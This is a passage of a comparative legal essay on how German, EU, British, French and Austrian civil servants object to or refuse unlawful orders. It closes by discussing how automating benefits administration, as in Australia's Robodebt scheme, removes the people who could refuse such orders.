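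### The German procedure, clause by clause

Both sections begin by making officials fully and personally responsible for the legality of their official acts. But the section before each one requires officials to carry out their superiors' orders. These duties conflict when an order is unlawful, and the remaining clauses determine which one prevails.

An official who doubts that an order is lawful must say so promptly. Under section 63, the objection goes to the immediate superior. Under section 36, it goes through official channels, which normally start with the same person. The doubt must concern legality, so officials still have to help with deportations or process naturalisations even if they oppose them politically.

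An official who still has doubts after a superior upholds the order must go to the next superior up. However, a staff council's guide for teachers, published by the Bezirksregierung Münster, a regional authority in western Germany, says that teachers "can" go to the next level, that they must carry out the order in the meantime, and that they are free of responsibility once the head teacher has upheld it. Section 36 grants that release only after the next level has confirmed the order, so a teacher who relied on the guide and stopped at the head teacher might still be responsible.

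Once the higher superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out and is not personally responsible for it. If the official asks, the superior must confirm it in writing. Neither section requires the superior to give reasons or to answer by a deadline.

The duty to comply and the release from responsibility do not apply to two kinds of order. The first is an order to do something that violates human dignity. taz gives the example of a police officer told to strip demonstrators naked in a public square in Magdeburg, the capital of Saxony-Anhalt. The second is an order to commit a crime or a regulatory offence (a minor breach that carries a fine), provided the official can recognise it as one. The sections do not attach this proviso to orders that violate human dignity. On a literal reading, an official who obeys such an order without recognising the violation is still responsible,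 although discipline requires some fault.

Many unlawful orders fall outside these exceptions. An official can refuse to break the speed limit in an office car to get a superior to a meeting on time, because speeding is a regulatory offence, but many breaches of the constitution carry no penalty. taz gives the example of a plan by the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) to teach refugee children in separate classes, using the curriculum of their home countries. In its view this would be unconstitutional discrimination, but a teacher would have to comply once superiors had confirmed the order. The teacher could argue that segregating the children violates their dignity, but would risk discipline if a court disagreed.

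If delay would be dangerous and there is no time to reach the higher superior, the immediate superior can demand that the official act at once. The official must then comply, with the same release from responsibility and the same exceptions as under the ordinary procedure. The superior must confirm the order in writing afterwards if the official promptly asks.

Remonstration also depends on the official having a superior. Bavaria's *Art. 32 Verantwortung für die Rechtmäßigkeit* mostly exempts elected mayors and heads of rural districts from the procedure. A district head who receives an order while carrying out state functions can still object, first to the head of the authority that gave it and then to the head of the next higher authority.

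### The European Union's version

Article 21a of the Staff Regulations (EUR-Lex, *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC)*) applies to officials of the EU institutions. It covers more kinds of objection than German law does, because an official must speak up about any order that seems "irregular or likely to give rise to serious difficulties", which can include a lawful but unwise order.

If the official objects in writing, the immediate superior must reply in writing. An official who finds that the reply is not a reasonable response to the concern must refer the question in writing to the next level. If that level confirms the order in writing, the official must carry it out unless it is "manifestly illegal" or breaches the relevant safety standards. A safety breach need not be manifest, so a laboratory technician does not have to show that the danger was obvious to everyone.

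| | German officials | EU officials |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for objecting | Doubts about legality | The order seems irregular or likely to cause serious difficulties |
| Superior's reply | Written confirmation if the official asks | Written if the objection was written |
| After confirmation by the next level | Must comply; no longer responsible | Must comply; no express release from responsibility |
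| Exceptions | Violations of human dignity; recognisable crimes and regulatory offences | Manifestly illegal orders; breaches of safety standards |
| Urgent orders | Only if delay is dangerous and the higher superior cannot decide in time | Whenever the immediate superior considers prompt action necessary |
| Protection for objecting | No express ban on retaliation in sections 63 and 36 | The official must not suffer "any prejudice" |
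| Damages owed to the employer | For intentional or grossly negligent breaches of duty | For serious misconduct |

German and EU law make different exceptions to the duty to obey orders. A German official may have to carry out a manifestly illegal order if breaking the law in question carries no penalty and does not violate human dignity, but an EU official never has to, whichever law the order breaks. However, an EU official may have to obey an order to commit an offence if the illegality is not manifest, whereas a German official whose unusual expertise allows them to recognise the offence must refuse.

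The grants official could therefore refuse under the EU rule, because the order to pay the forbidden instalment is manifestly illegal. Under the German rule, the official would have to pay it once two superiors had backed the order, unless paying it was also an offence.

Article 21a gives weaker protection when an order is urgent, because the superior who gave the order also decides whether it can wait. An EU official can at least ask for the order in writing, and the exceptions still apply.

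### Reporting an order to someone outside

An objection under either procedure stays within the hierarchy, but Articles 22a to 22c of the Staff Regulations also let officials report wrongdoing outside it. An official who learns of facts that suggest illegal activity harmful to the Union's interests, or a serious failure of professional duty, must report them in writing without delay. The official can report to the immediate superior, the head of the department or, if the official thinks it useful, the institution's secretary-general, or directly to the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF), which investigates fraud against the EU budget.

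Anyone who receives such a report must pass the evidence to OLAF. Suppose a head of unit orders an official to approve an invoice for work that nobody did. If the official objects in writing and explains the fraud, the head of unit must send OLAF evidence against himself. He may well not comply, but hiding the objection would be a further breach of duty.

Article 22b lets the official then take the information to the presidents of the Commission, the Council, the European Parliament or the Court of Auditors, or to the European Ombudsman, but not to journalists. The official must honestly and reasonably believe the information is substantially true, and must first have told OLAF or the institution and given it time to act, unless waiting would be unreasonable. Article 22c requires each institution to have a confidential procedure for complaints from officials who say they suffered for reporting.

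The Staff Regulations protect officials who object to an order more generously than those who report wrongdoing. Article 22a protects those who report only if they acted "reasonably and honestly", but Article 21a sets no such condition for objecting. This makes sense, because an unfounded objection takes up some of a superior's time, while an unfounded report can start an investigation into a colleague.

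In Germany, officials must keep official matters confidential, but the federal Act makes an exception for reports under the 2023 Whistleblower Protection Act. taz's *AfD und Beamte*, an opinion piece, suggests that the Whistleblower Protection Act may be more effective than remonstration. Officials once had to take complaints about unlawful conduct strictly through the hierarchy, but can now contact a central federal reporting office. Going to the press is much riskier, because a disciplinary proceeding may later find that the official did not meet the conditions for doing so.

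### From the first memo to the confirmed order

Suppose a German state agency plans to suspend disability payments to anyone who has moved twice in a year. A head of unit sends a caseworker a memo with the names of 40 claimants. The suspension is unlawful but is neither an offence nor a violation of human dignity. The claimants later win in court, and the state has to pay them €6,000 for interest and late fees on top of the missed benefits.

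Under sections 47 and 48 of the Status Act, officials commit a disciplinary offence if they culpably breach their duties. They must compensate the state for the resulting loss only if the breach was intentional or grossly negligent. If several officials caused the loss together, each is liable for all of it.

| Stage | What the caseworker does | Who may face discipline | Who may owe the €6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
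| Monday: the memo arrives | Suspends the payments without objecting | The caseworker and the head of unit | Either or both, if grossly negligent or worse |
| Wednesday: the head of unit rejects the caseworker's objection | Suspends the payments without going further | The caseworker and the head of unit | Either or both, if grossly negligent or worse |
| Friday: the head of division confirms the order in writing | Suspends the payments | The head of unit and the head of division | Either or both, if grossly negligent or worse |
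| Friday: the head of division confirms the order in writing | Refuses | The caseworker, for disobedience; the two superiors, for the order | Nobody, if the payments continue |

Suspending the payments on Wednesday would look more like a deliberate breach than it would have on Monday, because the objection shows that the caseworker suspected the suspension was unlawful. Someone who starts to object therefore has good reason to finish. The sections do not specify whether the caseworker must suspend the payments while the head of division considers the matter. The caseworker probably does not have to, since the emergency rule would hardly be necessary if officials always had to comply at once.

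However, the caseworker must refuse if the memo also contains an order to forge letters in which claimants give up their benefits, because anyone would recognise forgery as a crime. Even a signed confirmation of the order from the head of division would not excuse obeying it.

The head of division may also escape responsibility if the order came from above and she too objected and had it confirmed. Each official in the chain can do the same until responsibility reaches the minister, who is not a civil servant and does not fall under sections 47 and 48. The minister answers mainly to parliament and the voters, so if everyone below had objected properly, the state would probably have to bear the €6,000 itself.

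### How often officials object

Formal objections, known as remonstrations, seem to be rare. taz reports that they have played no great role in practice because officials mostly discuss their doubts informally. In 2025 the federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, ordered the border police to turn back asylum seekers. taz considers the order obviously unlawful but found no sign that anyone had remonstrated. It gives no figures, so its account is a reporter's impression.

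A low number of objections could mean that superiors are withdrawing doubtful orders after an informal conversation, perhaps because they know that a formal objection could follow. It could also mean that officials are carrying out orders they believe to be unlawful without telling anyone about their concerns. The border case fits the second explanation better because the minister did not withdraw his order, although some police officers may have thought it was lawful.

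Markus Thiel, a professor at the German Police University, told Heymann in *GdP-Vize löst Debatte zu AfD aus* that officials need not fear disciplinary consequences for misjudging a complicated legal question, unless they deliberately and repeatedly abuse the objection procedure. A German official who objects because of an honest mistake therefore risks much less than an American who refuses an order might, since American law may not protect a refusal based on a reasonable error.

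A superior can also punish an objector without disciplinary action, by assigning dull work or giving a poor appraisal. Sections 63 and 36 contain nothing like the EU's ban on prejudice, so the objector would have to rely on the state's general duty to protect its officials in their work and position. Trainees are more exposed than established officials, because the state can dismiss them at any time.

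### Saxony-Anhalt prepares for an AfD government

Remonstration became a political issue in 2026 because the AfD came close to governing a German state. Saxony-Anhalt's domestic intelligence service classifies the party's state branch as a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation. In August, shortly before the state election, Sven Hüber, deputy chair of a police union, wrote in the union's magazine about what should happen if the AfD took over an interior ministry. The same issue advised officers on how to object to orders, and a public argument followed about whether police could refuse to obey an AfD minister.

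German officials must judge each order by its content and may not refuse one because of the minister's party. Under both Acts, they serve "the whole people, not a party", whichever party governs. The oath does not change this. Saxony-Anhalt's officials swear to defend the federal and state constitutions, but Thiel told Heymann that no specific consequences follow from the oath, because the statutes set out the duties in detail.

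The AfD won the Saxony-Anhalt election on 6 September without an overall majority. *Hubig erinnert Beamte in Sachsen-Anhalt an Remonstrationspflicht* (2026) reports that the federal justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, then called on the state's officials to object to any unlawful instructions from an AfD government. Her examples included orders to stop processing naturalisation applications or marrying same-sex couples. A teachers' union published 37 questions and answers for its members. According to Rath (2026), in *Behörden in Sachsen-Anhalt*, the union told them that nobody could make them sing the national anthem every morning, and that history teachers could still discuss National Socialism if a new curriculum concentrated on 1813 to 1871.

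Some officials may not want to object. taz's opinion piece says that civil servants were the occupational group least likely to vote for the AfD, but 38 per cent of them did. It also argues that German officials learn to keep the state running rather than to contradict their superiors. A Bavarian interior minister once said that officials could not walk around all day with the constitution under their arm.

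A new government could also choose many of the people who would answer objections. Both Acts let governments temporarily retire, at any time, senior officials in certain posts that require agreement with the government's aims. At federal level these include state secretaries, the most senior officials in a ministry, while each state decides which posts to include. The AfD's candidate for premier, Ulrich Siegmund, spoke during the campaign of refilling 150 to 200 posts. The civil service federation replied that German law does not allow politically motivated dismissals, according to *Beamtenbund warnt Sachsen-Anhalts künftige Regierung* (2026). That is true of ordinary career officials, but a government that can replace the most senior officials does not need to dismiss the caseworkers below them.

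Saxony-Anhalt's state parliament was due to vote on 8 December 2026 on whether to elect the AfD's Siegmund as minister-president. He needed 42 votes to win either of the first two ballots (Deutschlandfunk, *AfD reicht Wahlvorschlag für Siegmund offiziell ein*, 2026). If both failed and the parliament decided against a new election, a majority of the votes cast would be enough in a third. Deutschlandfunk's *AfD-Politiker Siegmund will bereits am 8. Dezember als Ministerpräsident kandidieren* (2026) reported in November that the BSW, a small party, planned to abstain and the other parties refused to support him. On 3 December he was still three votes short (Kissmann, *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab*, 2026).

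### Clean hands or signed orders

Critics can fairly object that remonstration often ends with the unlawful act taking place anyway. The official who carries it out believes it is unlawful and has said so twice, yet the law frees that official of responsibility. This is uncomfortably close to the excuse "I was only following orders", which lawmakers wanted to abolish after the Nazi period. Officials can still use it if the order was confirmed, was not recognisably criminal, and did not violate human dignity. The release from responsibility may even encourage obedience by removing a worry that might otherwise have led the official to refuse.

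Defenders reply that the procedure forces superiors to commit themselves. A head of unit who hints at an order over the telephone may not be willing to put it in writing. The next superior has to take a position on an order they might otherwise never have heard of, and may stop it rather than share responsibility for it. If the order goes ahead, a document shows who insisted on it.

This reply is convincing when a superior is careless, acting alone or hoping not to leave a trace. In the disability example, the head of division might well withdraw the memo if she had known nothing about it. The reply is much less convincing when the order is the government's declared policy. Dobrindt gave his border order openly, and a minister who has campaigned on a measure will probably be happy to sign it. Remonstration therefore seems to work best against mistakes and misconduct in the middle of the hierarchy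 and worst against an unlawful policy from the top, which is what people in Saxony-Anhalt fear.

The signed confirmation can also be hard for outsiders to use. taz observes that the usual way to stop unlawful state action in Germany is for the people affected to sue. A written objection from inside the agency could help them, but confidentiality rules generally prevent the official from simply giving it to them, so the 40 claimants might never learn that their caseworker had agreed with them.

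Christian Thönnes, a legal scholar at a Max Planck Institute in Freiburg, proposes an independent office that would give officials a legal assessment on request. The office would help officials who are not lawyers, as the Comptroller General's advance decisions once helped American certifying officers, and would be particularly useful to an official deciding whether an order is criminal. But if it found an order unlawful but not criminal, the official would still have to obey the order once it was confirmed, unless lawmakers also changed section 36.

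Germany could adopt the EU's exception for manifestly illegal orders. Officials would then no longer have to carry out plainly unconstitutional instructions just because the act ordered carries no penalty. However, more officials would refuse lawful orders, such as a deportation or naturalisation, because they were wrongly certain that the orders were manifestly illegal. That risk seems acceptable if officials must still object first, because their superiors would then have two chances to explain why an order was lawful before anyone refused it.

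## Britain, France and Austria

German and EU officials dispute orders through their own hierarchy. Britain sends some disputes about public money to Parliament. France requires officials to disobey a small class of seriously harmful orders, and Austria's constitution lists two kinds of order that officials may refuse.

### The British accounting officer

The permanent secretary, the most senior civil servant in a British department, is normally also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (2025) sets four standards for any spending proposal:

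- regularity: it has a legal basis, Parliament's authority and the Treasury's consent, and fits the agreed budgets;
- propriety: it meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's expectations;
- value for money: it is good value for the public finances as a whole, compared with the alternatives or with doing nothing;
- feasibility: the department can carry it out accurately, sustainably and on time.

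An accounting officer can object to a lawful proposal because it wastes money. American law does not protect an official who refuses an order for that reason.

If a proposal fails one of the standards, the accounting officer first tries to get it changed. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer must ask for a formal written direction and say which standard the proposal fails. HM Treasury advises officers to consider whether they could justify the spending if challenged.

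Once the minister gives the direction, the officer must follow it "without further ado", and the minister bears responsibility for the decision. The officer sends the request and the direction to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, and to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office. The department also publishes both documents unless the public interest requires confidentiality, in which case the committee and the auditor still receive them.

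Civil Service World's *BIS permanent secretary Martin Donnelly seeks ministerial direction over Redcar* describes a typical request. The business secretary, Sajid Javid, wanted to pay £1.7 million to firms that took on apprentices from the closed Redcar steelworks. Donnelly asked for a direction because he was worried about the cost to taxpayers.

As in German remonstration, the official objects and a superior takes responsibility in writing. But a German confirmation usually stays in the file, while a British direction goes to people who can question the department in public. An accounting officer who lets bad spending through without a direction may have to explain it at a public hearing. The Treasury's rules on directions do not make the officer repay the money, which an American certifying officer may have to do.

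Most civil servants cannot use the procedure. According to an answer given to Parliament before September 2022, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 41 directions had been published since April 2011, and permanent secretaries or their acting replacements had requested 38 of them. A British grants official ordered to make a forbidden payment would have to take the problem to the permanent secretary.

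### How often ministers give directions

In early 2015 the Institute for Government counted 55 ministerial directions since 1990, only five of them since the 2010 election. The early figures may be too low. In Hansard's *HC Deb 23 February 1999 vol 326 c231W* (1999), the Prime Minister explained that until December 1994 departments had to tell the Treasury about directions on regularity and propriety, but not about those on value for money.

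Ministers gave seven directions in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*. Most of the 2020 directions concerned support for businesses during the pandemic. The business secretary, Alok Sharma, gave six that his department published in June.

Directions can increase for reasons other than worse behaviour by ministers. The Northern Ireland Audit Office says they can help a government deliver good policy quickly in extraordinary times, but can also be a sign of risk aversion, because an official who asks for one passes the blame for a doubtful decision to the minister. A low number of directions is as hard to interpret as the rarity of formal objections in Germany, and may also reflect ministers dropping bad proposals to avoid publicity.

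The published figures also leave out confidential directions. When a member of Parliament asked whether ministers had issued any since July 2024, Murray (2026) replied for the Treasury in *Ministerial Powers* that the department does not publish this information.

### Whether a direction can cover unlawful spending

A direction cannot make unlawful spending lawful. HM Treasury warns that a direction "does not permit unlawful action" and does not stop a court from ruling against the department. The government's summary of its April 2026 revision, which govdiff (2026) reproduces, mentions no change to this rule.

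However, a direction can allow spending that is irregular but not unlawful. Spending above a Treasury limit is irregular, and the Treasury can approve it afterwards if it would have agreed beforehand. But if a statute requires the Treasury's consent, spending without it is unlawful, and later consent does not make it lawful.

Ministers have used directions quite close to this line. During the pandemic, directions let the health and welfare departments exceed their spending limits. Civil Service World's *Perm secs told to seek ministerial directions to provide ‘statutory cover’* reports that two senior permanent secretaries told their colleagues to seek directions for Brexit spending if they were unsure that Parliament had approved it. An American official who spent more than Congress had appropriated would risk breaking the Antideficiency Act, whereas a British department must account to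 Parliament afterwards for any spending above its voted limits.

The Treasury's rules do not specify what an accounting officer should do if a minister directs a plainly unlawful payment. The officer must follow ministers' directions, but no direction permits unlawful action. A 2024 judgment on a different subject provides the answer.

### The FDA and the Rwanda policy

In 2022 the British government arranged to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda to claim asylum there instead. That June the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg indicated interim measures, which ask a state to hold off while a case continues, and no removals took place. Parliament responded with an Act in April 2024. Under section 5, only a minister could decide whether Britain would comply with an interim measure in a Rwanda case. The Cabinet Office then issued guidance that officials must carry out a removal if a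 minister decided to ignore such a measure.

The FDA, a union for senior civil servants, challenged the guidance in the High Court. The Civil Service Code, which forms part of officials' terms of employment, requires them to "comply with the law". The union argued that "the law" included international law, so officials would breach the Code by helping with the removal.

Chamberlain (2024), in *FDA, R (on the application of) v Minister for the Cabinet Office*, agreed with much of this argument. He held that, under the Strasbourg court's case law, deliberately ignoring an interim measure would clearly breach Article 34 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bars states from hindering applications to the court. He also held that "the law" in the Code generally includes international law. The Code expressly mentioned treaty obligations until 2006, when the government assured the unions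 that its shorter wording still covered them.

The union lost because Parliament had not incorporated Article 34 into domestic law. A treaty binds the United Kingdom internationally, but it becomes part of domestic law only if Parliament incorporates it. A minister who ignored an interim measure would therefore breach international law but not domestic law. Section 5 also expressly gave the minister a choice, and Chamberlain reasoned that there would be no choice if the minister could do only what international law allowed.

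The union's barrister had conceded that officials could not rely on the Code if a statute required a minister to breach international law. The judge thought the same must be true if a statute merely permitted the breach, because officials who refused would frustrate Parliament's intention either way. He concluded that officials who carried out the minister's decision would comply with the Code.

His remarks on domestic law matter more for unlawful orders in general. If lawyers advise that a policy might be unlawful, the minister may take the risk, and officials must carry out the policy. But they must refuse an instruction that is clearly contrary to domestic law. The government accepted that officials would have to refuse an instruction to defy a domestic court's order, which would bind them personally. The judge held that the duty also applies where officials would face no personal liability,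 because the legal limits on a minister bind those who act in the minister's name.

This reasoning might have helped the American engineer Standley, because the statute he relied on bound only the Secretary of Defense. It also means an accounting officer must refuse to make a clearly unlawful payment, even when given a direction.

### What the judgment leaves open

The judgment concerned a statute that gave a minister an express choice. It is less clear what officials should do if a minister decides to breach a treaty and no statute addresses the matter. The judge held that the Code generally forbids officials to put the country in breach of international law, but that ministers may in principle decide to do so. If the minister's decision always prevails, the Code's reference to international law mainly restricts decisions officials take themselves.

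He also did not have to decide what happens to an official who refuses. Officials can complain to the Civil Service Commission about an instruction that conflicts with the Code, but the Commission can only make recommendations. If the complaint does not resolve the matter and they still feel unable to carry out the instruction, the Code tells them to resign. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to refuse clearly unlawful instructions, since an official who does what the law requires should not have to give up the job.

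The guidance was never tested in practice. Local Government Lawyer's *Union loses High Court battle over Rwanda scheme and Civil Service Code* reported that the judgment came the day after a general election, and that Labour had indicated it would abandon the Rwanda policy. The FDA had complained that the guidance put officials in "an impossible position", but Dunton's (2024) *High Court rejects civil service union's Rwanda scheme challenge* reported that the union thought the judgment gave useful clarity.

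### The French duty to disobey

Article L121-10 of France's General Civil Service Code, which the union federation Solidaires FP (2024) quotes in a leaflet, requires officials to follow a superior's instructions unless an order is both manifestly illegal and likely to gravely compromise a public interest. La Grande Conversation's *Etat de droit* (2024) explains that officials have a duty, rather than a right, to disobey an order that meets both conditions, and risk punishment if they obey it.

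The French rule on unlawful orders comes from the *Langneur* judgment, which the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, gave on 10 November 1944. Langneur worked in a municipal unemployment service. On the mayor's instructions, he arranged benefits for people who were not entitled to them. The court held that these acts were obviously illegal and that he must have known they would gravely compromise the service. He could therefore be disciplined even though he had followed orders.

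*Langneur* was decided less than three months after the liberation of Paris, but it concerned improper benefit payments rather than crimes of the occupation. The French threshold is therefore much lower than the Israeli test, which requires an order that revolts the heart. The grants official could argue from *Langneur* that paying a programme Congress had expressly barred would also gravely compromise a public interest. A court might disagree if it considered a single $50,000 instalment a minor irregularity.

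The second condition stops officials from halting a public service over a trivial illegality, but it also means they must sometimes carry out an obviously illegal order. This can conflict with the French Penal Code, under which a superior's order does not excuse a manifestly illegal act. An official told to commit a minor but obvious offence could face discipline for refusing and prosecution for obeying. A court could avoid this result by treating any order to commit an offence as a grave threat to a public interest.

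French law also provides, in Article L121-9, that a subordinate's responsibility does not release the superior from theirs. After an order like the mayor's, both may be held responsible for the result, whereas a German official who objects properly can usually pass responsibility to a superior.

### Austria's two exceptions

Article 20 of Austria's Federal Constitutional Law requires officials to follow their superiors' instructions. They may refuse an instruction if the authority that gave it was not competent in the matter or if obeying would break the criminal law.

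The first exception depends on who gave the order and applies even if the act itself would be lawful. An Austrian caseworker could refuse an instruction from an adviser in another ministry who had no authority over the caseworker's office. The exception would also help staff who receive demands from a temporary team like DOGE, since they could ask what authority the team had before considering whether its demands were lawful.

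Under Austria's Civil Service Employment Act of 1979, an official who thinks an instruction is unlawful for some other reason must tell the superior before carrying it out, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. The superior must then put the instruction in writing, or the law treats it as withdrawn. The official does not have to ask for a written order, whereas a German official does.

The criminal exception is broader than it first appears, because section 302 of the Austrian Criminal Code makes it a crime for officials to knowingly abuse their official powers with the intention of harming someone's rights. If an Austrian caseworker received the same memo as the German caseworker, suspending 40 claimants' disability payments, and knew that the claimants were entitled to the payments, stopping them might be a crime under this section. The caseworker could therefore refuse. A caseworker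 who only suspected that the memo was unlawful would not be knowingly abusing the power, and so would probably have to object and then comply with a written instruction.

Article 20 permits refusal but does not require it. However, the Criminal Code punishes officials who obey criminal orders, so in practice they have a duty to refuse them.

### A public record, a duty or a fixed list

The table applies the three systems to four orders.

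| Order | Britain | France | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a lawful but wasteful subsidy | The accounting officer asks for a direction, then pays | Obey | Obey |
| Pay a grantee when lawyers disagree about whether the payment is lawful | The minister may take the risk; officials obey | Obey | Object, then obey a written instruction |
| Pay a programme that the law bars by name | Refuse | Refuse, if the payment would gravely compromise a public interest | Refuse if paying would be a crime; otherwise object, then obey a written instruction |
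| Suspend disability payments that the claimants are plainly owed | Refuse | Probably refuse | Refuse if stopping the payments would be a crime; otherwise object, then obey a written instruction |

A British direction creates a public record but does not stop the spending. It probably deters a minister who would be embarrassed to defend a decision. Sharma's directions show that ministers will sign them readily when they expect the public to approve.

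The French duty to refuse can stop an order only if an official is willing to judge both how obvious the illegality is and how much harm the order would do. An official who misjudges either may be punished for refusing a valid order or for obeying one that the law required them to refuse. Most officials will probably obey unless the case is extreme.

Austria's list is easier to apply, especially when the superior plainly lacks authority. But like the German rules, it may not cover an order that breaks an important law but is not criminal.

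Britain's practice of publication could strengthen the other systems. If Austrian or German superiors had to send disputed written orders to a parliamentary committee, someone outside the ministry could act on the objection. The committee would need to protect personal information and could not examine every minor dispute. But the 40 claimants would be more likely to learn that their caseworker had thought the suspension unlawful.

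## What is lost when software carries out the order

All these rules depend on an unlawful order having to pass through someone who could object to it. Suppose again that a political appointee wants a benefits agency to stop disability payments to anyone who has moved twice in a year, which the statute does not allow. If 100 caseworkers handle the payments, the appointee has to get the instruction to all of them, but if software does, someone can stop the payments by changing a setting.

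### What a refusal does

A caseworker's refusal has several useful effects even if a colleague later carries out the order. The caseworker has to receive the order to refuse it, so at least one person outside the appointee's circle learns of it. Software can store an instruction, but nobody learns of it that way until a person reads the record. An agency could have its system copy certain instructions to an inspector general or a congressional committee. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by a group of legal scholars, asks whether AI systems could report wrongdoing to Congress automatically. It expects that by default they won't, because engineers will have to build government systems to keep secrets.

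The caseworker also judges the order against the statute and the claimant's circumstances. Conventional benefits software cannot do this, because it applies the rule it contains to a claimant's record and cannot check that rule against the law. A system built on a language model might be able to assess whether an instruction is legal, but the agency would have to want that assessment and let it stop the order from being carried out.

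Delay is easier to reproduce in software. A statute could require a 30-day wait before any new rule takes effect, which would give a court time to intervene. If the wait is only a software setting, whoever changes the rule can probably remove the wait too.

When a civil servant refuses an order, the appointee who gave it needs a replacement, who must also decide whether to take part. Software removes this second decision, since every copy of a program follows the same instructions. In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that the number and continuity of civil servants make government resistant to sudden change. Replacing tens of thousands of them is a huge undertaking, they write, while swapping one AI system for another would be much simpler.

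Software keeps better records than people do. It can log every instruction, with the time and the account that sent it, whereas a caseworker may object only in conversation. But if a log entry shows only that someone set an address limit to two, an auditor cannot learn from it whether anyone thought the limit unlawful. A caseworker can testify years later that they thought so, and can describe how the superior replied and who else was in the room.

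### Four legal devices without a person

The law influences officials mostly through what they could lose by obeying or refusing an order. Software has no job, money or freedom to lose. Lawfare's agenda adds that human subordinates have their own moral and political commitments and may worry about prosecution under a later president.

| Device | Whom the law addresses | What triggers it | What remains when software acts |
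|---|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse (US) | An employee or job applicant | A personnel action taken because the person refused an order that would require them to break the law | Protection for covered staff who refuse to approve or configure the software, if doing so would break the law |
| Certifying liability (US) | The certifying officer | An unlawful payment | The officer's liability, with relief likely if there was good evidence that the system worked; nothing if the software withholds money |
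| Military duty to disobey | The soldier | An order to commit a crime that the soldier recognises, or that an ordinary person would | The liability of the commander and of anyone who knowingly helps to launch the attack |
| Remonstration (Germany) | An official with civil servant status | Doubts about an order's legality | An objection by officials who approve or maintain the rules; none in individual cases |

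Automation weakens certifying liability least, because a named officer must still vouch for the payment even if a computer calculated it. But this liability would not stop the appointee's plan, because the plan withholds money rather than paying it out.

More is lost when software replaces soldiers, who have a duty to refuse unlawful orders. A commander who orders an unlawful attack is responsible whether soldiers or autonomous weapons carry it out. But near Kafr Qasim, most platoons ordered to shoot people returning after curfew let them go home, and a weapon that simply executed the order would have shot them. Lawfare's agenda asks whether military AI should contain legal limits that commanders cannot easily override, and whether an enemy could exploit those limits.

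### The people who remain

Even a fully automated system needs people to approve its rules, configure it, keep it running and audit it. An instruction to do any of this is an order, and section 2302 does not exclude orders about software. It is harder to determine whether following the instruction would require that particular employee to break the law.

The official who approves the appointee's rule probably has the best claim, especially if the statute requires that official's office to pay claimants. The engineer who enters the rule has a less certain claim, since the statutory duty may belong to someone else, as in Standley's case. A technician who only keeps the servers running has a weak claim.

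An auditor could refuse an order to report falsely that the system complies with the statute, because knowingly making a false official statement can be a crime. An auditor told only to examine something else is in a position closer to that of Fisher, who would have broken no law by staying out of the tribal election.

A German official could object to any of these instructions, because remonstration requires only a doubt about legality. But the procedure does not cover contractors or government staff on ordinary employment contracts, who may well do much of the technical work.

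Automation also leaves far fewer people to refuse. If each person who receives the order has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 caseworkers refuses is over 99 per cent. If five people approve and configure the software instead, the chance is about 23 per cent. However, an engineer's refusal can protect every claimant until the agency finds another engineer, while a caseworker's refusal protects only that caseworker's claimants.

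The engineer must also decide whether to refuse earlier than a caseworker would, and with less information. A caseworker who opens a file might see that a claimant moved into hospital and back out, and is obviously still disabled. Months earlier, the engineer may have seen only a request for a new address check. Running the rule on old records would show how many payments it would stop, but the engineer would need to know the statute to recognise that stopping them was unlawful.

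Carrying out orders through software weakens any legal test that depends on manifest illegality. An order to cut off a particular disabled person may be plainly unlawful to anyone who reads the file, but the same order may look harmless as a line in a technical specification. An engineer who obeys it therefore has a better excuse, and one who refuses has a harder case to prove.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, automated an unlawful calculation to recover welfare benefits that the government believed it had overpaid. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on what they had earned in each fortnight. Robodebt used the pay that employers had reported to the tax office. If the person did not explain a discrepancy, the system spread that pay evenly over the period the employer had given.

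Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits. If the employer reported the whole year as the period of work, the system would count A$500 of earnings in every fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing. It could then demand repayment of benefits the person had been fully entitled to.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, according to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The new scheme initially covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken more than 43 years to review at the old rate.

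Robodebt's expected savings depended on involving as few staff as possible. Its designers left the compliance division's telephone number out of letters so that people would have to respond online. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

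*Fearful and forceless* (Jones) reports that the government unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the following year.

Several officials recognised the legal problem before the scheme began. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, recounts that David Mason, a policy official at the Department of Social Services, wrote in November 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The department's own lawyers raised a similar concern. In January 2015 Mason's colleague Murray Kimber said the scheme would need new legislation, and another colleague, Andrew Whitecross, told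 the Department of Human Services, which had devised the scheme, that it was probably unlawful.

Human Services got round these objections by describing the scheme differently. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, told Kimber and another official that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging would be central to it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that this was serious corrupt conduct.

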